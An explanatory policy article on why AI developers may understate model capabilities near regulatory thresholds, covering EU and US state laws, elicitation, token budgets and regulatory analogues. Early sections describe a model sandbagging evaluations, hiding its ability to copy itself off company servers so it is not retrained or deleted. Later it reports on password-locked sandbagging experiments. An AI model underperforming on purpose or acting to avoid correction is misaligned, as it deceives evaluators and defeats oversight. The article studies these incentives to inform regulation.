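# Developer incentives to understate AI capability near regulatory thresholds

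## What are capability thresholds and caps, and who measures them?

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra duties or safeguards begin to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The abilities are mostly dangerous ones, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have passed laws with specific rules for the most advanced models, and the leading AI companies have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. Under almost all of these laws and policies, the company that develops a model also measures it and judges whether it has reached the threshold, even though the company has a stake in the result.

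A capability cap is a level of ability that a model may not exceed at all. It is stricter than a threshold, above which a developer may still train and sell the model by meeting extra requirements, such as testing it more thoroughly or reporting to an authority. If a model exceeds a cap, the developer can comply only by making it weaker.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and three co-authors, proposes such a ceiling. It calls for governments to prevent the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, for twenty years. The plan would do this by limiting the general intelligence of AI systems so that none becomes superhuman at general tasks. A cap depends on measurement as much as a threshold does, because somebody would have to decide what counts as superhuman and which tests reveal it.

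Neither the EU nor any of the three states has a cap of this kind in force. The EU's outright bans apply to practices and products. The newest, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. As the law firm William Fry explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaches this ban if it intends its system to produce such images, or if it leaves that output foreseeable and reproducible without adequate safeguards. The ability to produce the images is not a breach on its own.

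Capability is hard to legislate about because nobody can test a model before it exists. Lawmakers have instead used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which they regulate a model or presume it highly capable. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total before training starts from the size of the model and its training data. A model's cumulative training compute is the sum of all the computation that the law counts towards it.

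Compute tracks ability only loosely, since better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. The amount of compute used is also hard for anyone outside the company to check, a difficulty California's legislature evidently saw. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must review the state's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the law.

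### How a measurement can come out low

A model's test results depend a good deal on how testers run the test. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, software tools, more attempts at each task, or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). Researchers define a model's actual capability as the best performance anyone could get from it with the best current methods. A more practical definition is the best performance a well-funded user could get from it within a fixed period.

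Under-elicitation is testing that shows less than the model can do, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a team unintentionally under-elicits a model if it tests programming skill only in Python without knowing that the model is much stronger in other languages.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and either the developer or the model can cause it. For example, a developer could learn which persuasion test a regulator uses, fine-tune its model to do badly on that test, and then sell a model that persuades very well. Volkswagen similarly equipped millions of diesel cars with software that lowered emissions only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

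A model sandbags of its own accord if it does badly on purpose because of aims it acquired in training. For example, it might hide from others, including its developer, that it can copy itself out of the company's servers, because the developer could retrain or delete it on finding out.

Sandbagging by a developer and sandbagging by a model can be hard to separate. Suppose a company trains a model to pursue company profits, and the training data include documents on what a failed evaluation costs. The model could infer that a low score is good for business and deliberately underperform, although no employee asked it to. That would be sandbagging by the model, and whether the developer shares the blame depends on what its staff knew. Intent is hard to prove in any of these cases, because a careless test and a rigged one can produce the same score.

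### What triggers duties today

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model (one that can handle a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots) as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better model. The provider of a model in this class must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Article 51 of the Act, in the copy that activeMind.legal hosts, requires an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" but sets no score.

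In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The provider may argue in the notification that the model lacks these capabilities, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

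The threshold has become outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary means of complying with the Act, wrote in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed some 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, by the journalist Bertuzzi (2026), reports that the Commission had not committed to doing so as of April 2026. If the threshold stays the same, more providers will have reason to contest the presumption, and the Commission will decide those cases using capability evidence that the providers themselves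 submit.

The three US states use almost identical wording to define a "frontier model" as a broad, general model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models qualify so far, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

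If the developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a "frontier AI framework". The legislature leaves the company to set its own capability thresholds. Under the statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The same clause appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315.

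California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. In the version the Illinois Senate passed, the requirements for a framework and a yearly outside audit begin in January 2028.

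Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before any state required one. Each company names the capabilities that worry it, describes the level at which it will add safeguards, tests its own models and decides whether they have reached that level.

| Regime | What triggers duties | Who determines it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation | Provider counts compute and notifies; Commission decides | In force |
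| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; then the developer's own capability thresholds | Developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Developer | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Developer | Enacted; framework duty from January 2028 (Senate version) |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability thresholds, for example on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Company policy |
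| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | OpenAI | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical Capability Levels" | Google DeepMind | Company policy |

The company policies are no longer purely voluntary. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it has published and may not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. It can still change the framework, including its thresholds, but it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

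### From model to verdict

Six choices come between training a model and announcing that it has not reached a threshold. For example, a developer's framework might call for tighter security once a model can complete 20 of 40 simulated network break-ins.

The developer first chooses which version of the model to test. The options usually include snapshots from different stages of training and the product that customers will use. There may also be a helpful-only version, which has had no refusal training, so testers can measure its ability without interference from safeguards. The product may refuse to attack a network that it could have broken into, and the test would score that refusal as a failure.

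The developer also chooses the tests. The same model will score very different percentages on forty easy break-ins and forty hard ones. European regulators have no official test to hold the developer to. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the Act's timetable.

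The developer then decides how much elicitation to do. Suppose two teams test the same model on the same break-in, and the model succeeds in one of every five attempts on average. If the first team allows only one attempt, it has a 20 per cent chance of recording a success. If the second team allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works, its chance is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

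The developer's staff also have discretion in scoring. They decide whether an attempted break-in that nearly succeeded earns partial credit, and whether a run that ended because the test software crashed counts as a failure or is excluded. Each rule may be defensible and still change the total score by a few points, which matters when the score is near the threshold.

The score is then compared with the threshold. Suppose the model completed 18 of the 40 break-ins, or 45 per cent, and the threshold is 50 per cent. With so few tasks, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the model's true rate could well be 35 or 55 per cent. A cautious developer allows for this with a safety margin, acting at a measured score below the level it thinks dangerous. It might act at 35 per cent, which would put this model over the limit when it would otherwise be under. Under the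 state laws and the company frameworks, the developer sets both the threshold and the margin.

The decision rests with the company's management, even under the EU's Code of Practice, the most detailed of these regimes. A signatory must run a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, but it writes its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and judges whether the model meets them. It must also describe whether governments or other outsiders influence its choice to proceed, and "none" appears to be a permissible answer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign, all concerning people at the provider: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

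The developer therefore controls all six steps unless someone intervenes. California and New York require it to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't require it to use any. The Illinois auditor will check compliance with the statute, which is different from measuring the model. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, so it would probably not apply to a developer that tests lightly and reports the results accurately.

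The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

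## When does a developer gain from a low measurement?

A developer gains from understating a model's ability if the low result saves more money than the developer can expect to lose should someone find out. Call the saving S, the chance that a regulator detects and punishes the understatement p, and the resulting loss L. Understating pays when

S > p × L

A developer that understates a model's capability saves what the extra duties would have cost. This saving includes the running cost of safeguards, sales the developer would have lost while its staff finished tests and safeguards, and revenue from customers who would have left because a safeguard blocked their legitimate work. If the developer is caught, its loss includes fines, sales that a regulator stops and damage to its reputation. The break-even chance of detection is the saving divided by the loss. If the saving is €30 million and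 the loss is €100 million, a developer that cares only about money will understate whenever it puts the chance of detection below 30 per cent.

A developer's chance of avoiding regulation by understating a model's capability depends on how far the model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer's duties begin when its model completes 20 of 40 simulated break-ins. A model that completes 21 needs only two more failures to fall below the threshold, and nobody could distinguish those from bad luck. A model that completes 38 needs 19 more, which any competent retest would expose. The incentive to understate is strongest just above the threshold, where a model's score exceeds it by less than the margin of error.

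### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of €20 billion and earns half of it from one model. A high test result would delay the model's launch by two months, which is worth about €1.67 billion in revenue. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The largest possible fine here is €600 million, so on these figures the developer would gain from understating the result even if it were certain to be caught.

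However, the delayed revenue overstates the developer's loss, because a late launch also saves two months of running costs and some customers will buy later. If 30 per cent of that revenue would have been profit, the gain from avoiding the delay falls to €500 million and the break-even chance of detection is 83 per cent. The developer might also delay only in the EU. If the EU accounts for 30 per cent of the model's sales, that delay costs €150 million in profit, and the break-even chance drops to 25 per cent. The maximum fine stays at €600 million because it depends on worldwide turnover.

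The European Commission can also tell a provider to withdraw its model from the EU market. Six months without EU sales would cost this developer another €450 million in profit. The table adds that case and two others. In one, the law's requirements increase in small steps (a graduated duty), so crossing any single threshold delays the launch by only two weeks. In the other, a capability cap forces the developer to sell a weaker model for a year, earning half as much.

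| Assumptions | Saving | Loss if detected | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month delay worldwide, counted as revenue | €1,667m | €600m | None: pays even at 100% |
| Two-month delay worldwide, counted as profit | €500m | €600m | 83% |
| Two-month delay in the EU only, counted as profit | €150m | €600m | 25% |
| As above, with six months' withdrawal from the EU | €150m | €1,050m | 14% |
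| Graduated duty: two-week delay worldwide, counted as profit | €115m | €600m | 19% |
| Cap: half the model's profit for a year | €1,500m | €600m | None: pays even at 100% |

A cap creates the largest temptation to understate capability because the developer can't get past it by doing extra work. No fine within the legal limit would deter this developer, so a government that wanted a cap would need to impose heavier penalties or be able to measure models itself.

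More frequent checks can also make understating unprofitable. Suppose outside testers re-examine one model in ten and always catch an understatement when they do. The expected fine is €60 million, and understating is profitable in every row of the table. If they re-examine every second model, the expected fine rises to €300 million, and understating loses money under the graduated duty and in both cases where the delay affects only the EU.

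The calculation leaves out several things. In a close race, a two-month delay may cost more than two months' sales, because customers who switch to a rival may not come back. But a developer that sells to banks and governments could lose more from a scandal than from any fine. The largest fine the law allows is also not the most likely one. In California, SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, so a developer there would mainly risk its reputation and its contracts.

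### Choosing not to look

The inequality assumes that the developer knows what its model can do. A developer that never finds out has nothing to conceal, and it may get the same low result at less risk. Economists have studied such deliberate ignorance since the 1980s, mostly in firms that can test their products for quality or danger before selling them.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will decline to test only if the law requires it to disclose the results. If testing is free and disclosure is optional, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller does best to test and publish. If disclosure is compulsory, a law-abiding seller is silent only when it hasn't tested, so buyers have no reason to infer a bad result from its silence.

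Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied the more realistic case in which testing costs money and buyers can't tell whether a firm has tested. They proved that information about risk is worth more to a firm that is allowed to withhold bad news, so firms learn less about their products when disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose half of all products are safe and half are risky, and a firm earns 25 if buyers know its product is safe, 9 if they know it is risky, and 16 if they know only the average risk. (These profits come from the formula (10 − h)²/4, where h, the harm buyers expect, is 0, 4 or 2 respectively.) Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests has an equal chance of earning 25 or 9, which averages 17, so testing is worth 1 more than staying ignorant.

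If disclosure is voluntary and half the firms have tested, those with bad results keep quiet, and buyers can't distinguish them from firms that never tested. Buyers become warier of all silent firms, which earn about 13.4 each. A firm that tests has an equal chance of earning 25 or 13.4. That averages 19.2, which is 5.8 more than it would earn without testing. Any firm whose test costs between 1 and 5.8 will therefore test only if it can hide the result.

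A developer near a capability threshold has even less reason to test its model thoroughly. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must disclose what it learns still gains a little from knowing, because it can set a price that suits the risk. A threshold offers the developer no such gain. It takes on new duties if a thorough test finds that the model has crossed the line, and otherwise carries on as it would have after a superficial test. Suppose a thorough test has a one in five chance of showing a crossing, and the duties would cost €500 million. Running the test then costs the developer an average of €100 million, plus the price of the test itself.

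Not running a test is also safer for a developer than lying about the result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out whether a firm holds a test result, since it can issue subpoenas and question staff under oath. Neither power helps if nobody ran the test. The developer has made no false statement, and its employees have little to report.

Testing only a little can also keep a measurement low. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models estimated danger as the highest level that any test has confirmed. This estimate is a lower bound, and missing or weak tests can only reduce it. If the tests are equally sensitive throughout the range above a threshold, the chance of noticing a crossing is 1 − e^(−rd), where r is their sensitivity and d is how far the model has passed the threshold. When r × d equals 1, testers notice 63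 per cent of crossings, and halving the sensitivity reduces this to 39 per cent. Bova and colleagues attribute gaps in testing partly to competition between AI companies, which discourages spending on tests, so a low estimate does not prove that a developer intended to deceive.

One remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would solve the problem if governments could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but they point out that existing rules are crude. US bicycle manufacturers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but they need not check whether the smoke is toxic. A rule that requires an AI developer to evaluate its model but lets it choose the tests is even looser.

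Another remedy is strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers then expect compensation and stop worrying about the risk, so bad news no longer hurts sales. The firm still wants to know the risk because it will have to pay for any harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing and again has an incentive to stay ignorant. Strict liability would probably do less for catastrophic AI risks than for faulty mattresses, since the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

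Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, depending on the costs, so this research is not a general argument against disclosure laws. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concluded that sellers should be required to disclose what they know, because voluntary disclosure leads them to spend too much on acquiring information. The narrower lesson for AI is that a law attaching duties to what a developer discovers also needs to specify how hard the developer must look.

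### Contesting the EU's presumption

The clearest legal way for a provider to gain from a low result is to contest the AI Act's presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52* as amended up to July 2026, allows this only "exceptionally" and because of the model's specific characteristics. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that claims its model does not match the most advanced ones should support the claim with benchmark results.

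Those results may be forecasts, because a provider that expects to exceed the threshold has to notify the Commission before it has a finished model to test. It may extrapolate from smaller models instead. A deliberately low forecast would be hard to distinguish from a cautious one until training ended.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model was trained with 10^26. The guidelines also strongly advise providers to describe the model's size, training data and training methods, which would help the Commission spot an implausibly low score. A provider can't succeed by arguing that its safeguards make a capable model safe, because the Commission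 treats safeguards as a way to fulfil the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

The duties continue while the Commission decides, and if it accepts the argument, they end when the provider learns of the decision. A low score therefore can't bring a launch forward by this route, so the worked example is wrong to count the two-month delay as the saving. The provider would save the later cost of evaluations, incident reports and security, which could still be substantial over a model's lifetime.

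The provider of an exempted model must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the original information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse the exemption. It can also designate the model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

Some providers will have a good case, because the standard rises with the best models. A developer a generation behind its rivals could exceed 10^25 FLOP and truthfully report that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission therefore can't treat every low score as suspicious, but a developer closer to the frontier could make the same argument less honestly.

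### What firms did near other regulatory lines

Firms in other industries have faced sharp regulatory thresholds for decades. Some changed their products to stay on the side of a threshold that cost them less, which is generally lawful. Others left their products unchanged and misreported them.

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on extra legal duties, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and sharing profits with its staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms dropped sharply between 49 employees and 50. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 per cent had the same number the next year, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47.

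The economists estimated from the shape of the distribution that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They doubted that misreporting of firm size explained much, arguing that workers are hard to hide and that France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, came to a different conclusion. They recalculated each firm's headcount from the social security records of individual workers, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer workers than they employed rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent at the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms with 50, by two among firms with 51, and so on, in each case bringing the declared figure to 49.

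The false figures also seem to have helped firms avoid the duty to have a works council. The share of firms with one jumped from around 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount passed 49, so in practice the duty depended on the declaration. Firms risked little by misreporting, since the number had no direct effect on their taxes and tax inspectors gave it little attention. Some firms probably did keep their headcount down, because Garicano and colleagues found that employees worked longer hours in firms just below the threshold. But misreporting explains the spike better, because the spike disappears in records that employers can't easily manipulate.

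This case closely resembles self-assessment by an AI developer, because the firm supplies the number that triggers its own duties. But the researchers could compare that number with payroll records. Training compute can similarly be checked against cloud bills and hardware logs, while a capability score can be checked only by repeating the test.

Japanese car manufacturers changed their cars to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets. The targets fall in steps as a car's weight rises, so a little extra weight can move it into an easier class. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, measured how many cars clustered at the weights where the target drops. They estimated that manufacturers had made 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars use more fuel, which works against the policy's purpose,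 and they are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee's back-of-the-envelope estimate of the cost is around $1 billion a year.

Their theory also applies to compute thresholds. When compliance depends on an attribute other than the one the regulator cares about, firms have a reason to change the measured attribute, and they distort it more when it is easier to change. Regulators use training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability, so developers may change how much compute they use, or how they count it, without making their models safer. The comparison with cars doesn't hold for capability tests, because a model's score depends on how much effort the testers make, while a car's weight is the same whoever weighs it.

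The chipmaker Nvidia has repeatedly designed products around US export limits. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then offered the A800, a version of its A100 with the same processing power but slower connections (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600), and later the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both were legal to export at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so a chip that complied with the limits was still good enough to train a leading model.

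The government tightened the rule in October 2023 to cover both chips, and Nvidia produced the H20, which has far less processing power. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Designing a product to stay below a threshold is risky if the regulator can change the threshold. An AI developer could likewise weaken a model to stay below a threshold, but someone with access to the model may be able to restore the missing ability with fine-tuning, whereas Nvidia's customers can't easily turn an H20 into an H100.

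Volkswagen falsified the measurement itself. US regulators publicly disclosed its emissions-cheating software in September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured exhaust gases on the road. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and has put the total cost at more than €30 billion. The risk of such a loss did not prevent the fraud, presumably because the people responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught. The researchers found the discrepancy with only a few cars and portable equipment. Outsiders can also buy access to an AI model, but it may refuse tasks it is able to do, and the developer does not release the helpful-only version, which is trained to attempt them.

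Weakening a model until it falls below a threshold is lawful design, as with Nvidia's A800 chip, and a capability cap would require it. Reporting a low score for a model the developer knows to be stronger is false reporting, as in Volkswagen's emissions tests. Light testing is neither, because the developer reports the result accurately and doesn't weaken the model.

### Reasons to show high ability

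Developers also have strong reasons to make their models look capable. Customers compare benchmark results before choosing a model, investors pay more for a company at the frontier, and many researchers want to work on the best systems. A low score that satisfied a regulator could cost the developer more in lost sales than it saved in compliance costs.

There is good evidence of selective testing that makes models look better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

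Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 versions can raise the reported score even if none is better than the others. If the scores vary at random around the same true level, following a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above that level and the lowest about two below. A developer that can choose which version to show a regulator could therefore use the same method to get a low score.

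Liability gives developers reasons to be open about dangerous abilities, though it doesn't always favour testing. If a developer plays down what its model can do and a customer then uses the model to cause serious harm, internal messages showing that staff knew better would be very damaging in court. A developer that never tested the model for dangerous abilities would have fewer such messages, but a court might regard the failure to test as negligent.

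Some developers also support regulation, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53 before California enacted it. A company that argues for rules on advanced AI strengthens its case by announcing that its own model has reached a dangerous level, and strict rules can burden rivals that have fewer safety staff. The announcement may also work as advertising, because it implies that the model is powerful. These motives may partly explain why developers have sometimes declared early that a model had reached a threshold.

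However, developers earn most of their commercial rewards for general ability, while most capability thresholds concern dangerous abilities. Few customers choose a chatbot for its score on a bioweapons test. A developer could try to benefit twice by advertising high scores in programming and science while reporting low scores on hacking and pathogens.

*AI Sandbagging* showed in 2024 that a dishonest developer could make a model understate its dangerous capabilities. With suitable prompts, models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did badly on tests of those capabilities but still did well on harmless ones. The researchers also fine-tuned models to hide specific abilities unless the user supplied a password. These experiments are not evidence that any company has done this.

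A low dangerous-capability score alongside high general scores is more believable when the two kinds of ability are less closely related. Finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one, so it would look odd if a leading programming model failed easy hacking tasks. A regulator could predict each dangerous-capability score from the general scores of similar models and ask the developer about any large gap. Knowledge of pathogens is easier to separate from general ability because a developer can remove relevant texts from the training data. A low score might then be genuine.

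The split would help least under Article 52(2), where the usual argument is about general ability. A provider would have to persuade the Commission that its model is well behind the best ones while telling customers that it is one of the best.

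## How can limited testing effort make a model look weaker than it is?

Every test has to stop somewhere, so a low score from light testing isn't suspicious in itself. The team may have had an honest reason to stop that would have applied whatever the score, such as running out of time or knowing no better method. But it may also have stopped partly because a low score was convenient. For example, a team might spend a month improving its prompts for a coding benchmark that customers read, then accept the first low score on a hacking test. Outsiders can rarely tell the difference, because a published result doesn't show why the testers stopped.

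Error checking can introduce the same bias. If staff search for bugs after a surprisingly high score but not after a low one, they will remove the errors that raise scores and leave the ones that lower them. This can happen unintentionally, and each correction will look like good practice.

Cheap work after training can change a model's scores substantially. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the score by the same amount. Most techniques had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 per cent of what the original training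 did.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples was Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains they estimated apply to particular tests, not to ability in general. Leading models now routinely reason step by step and use tools, so testers get some of these gains without extra effort.

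### Prompts, tools and scaffolding

A prompt is the text a model receives at the start of a task. In the research that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, adding a few solved examples to the prompt had a compute-equivalent gain above 26 on one set of language tests, though less on others. Testers who use a weak prompt often don't know of a better one. A developer can exploit this by testing with one plain prompt and no examples, which would look reasonable in a report. An outsider could show that the prompt was weak only by finding a better one, which takes access to the same model and tests.

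Scaffolding is the software around a model that runs its commands, returns the results and keeps track of its work over many steps. An honest team may keep an old scaffold to compare new models with earlier ones, or because nobody has had time to rewrite it. But a developer that sells a coding assistant has usually built a good scaffold for that product. If it tests the model's hacking ability with a much simpler one, its customers get a more capable system than the one it measured.

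This mismatch is easier to spot than a weak prompt if the developer describes both scaffolds in detail, but descriptions of elicitation tend to be general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety documents, gave one framework 75 per cent for justifying its elicitation methods. The framework listed fine-tuning, tools and teams of cooperating models, but omitted details such as how much compute the developer would use for fine-tuning.

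### Token budgets

Testers usually set a token budget, a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write during one attempt. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it would have finished with a larger budget.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how a model's token budget affects its performance on hacking tasks. It reported results as 80 per cent time horizons. This measure is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes four times out of five. The horizon of the best models was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a capability threshold were set at 8 hours, the same models would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

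A low token limit understates a model's ability most on the longest tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human would need. AISI's test The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Long attacks like this are also closer than short puzzles to what capability thresholds are meant to catch.

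*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI also ran with the security company Irregular. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warned that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold.

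Cost is a weak excuse for a low budget in tests like these. At 50 million tokens, one attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At those prices, a developer could run 100 tasks ten times each for around $10,000, far less than the €500 million that a delayed launch cost in the worked example above. Newer models may cost more to run, and developers also need staff to build the tests and read the results.

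Testers can have good reasons for a low budget. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests because without it the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. It acknowledges that the limit and a simple scaffold understate what the models can do, but accepts this so that it can compare them. A developer could give the same explanation truthfully, or could adopt it after seeing that a larger budget would take its model over a threshold.

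Developers can show how their choice of token budget affects a model's score by publishing scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it levelled off much earlier, more tokens would probably not have changed the result. Readers can't tell which case applies when they see a score at only one budget.

Testing with a small compute budget doesn't always understate a model's capability by much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. They ran each task ten times per model and let the models submit new answers after a first attempt. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gains.

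| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain from more tokens (points) | Gain from resubmitting answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
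| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from more tokens on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, so keeping to the usual budget there would lower a model's score very little. In AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

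Newer models usually made better use of large testing budgets than older ones, so a limit that was generous for last year's models can be too low for this year's. A developer might keep the old limit because it has not yet noticed the problem, or it might notice and keep the limit anyway.

### Number of attempts

Suppose a developer's threshold is a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a particular test server, and its model succeeds in 7 per cent of single attempts. With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

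1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

A model might score far below the threshold when given one attempt and just above it when given ten. Both scores would be accurate, and a developer could defend reporting either.

The calculation assumes that someone can recognise a success. An attacker knows when a break-in has worked, but an amateur with ten recipes for a poison can't tell which is right without trying them. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model scores 7 per cent because it always solves seven of 100 tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts at each task will still produce a score of 7 per cent.

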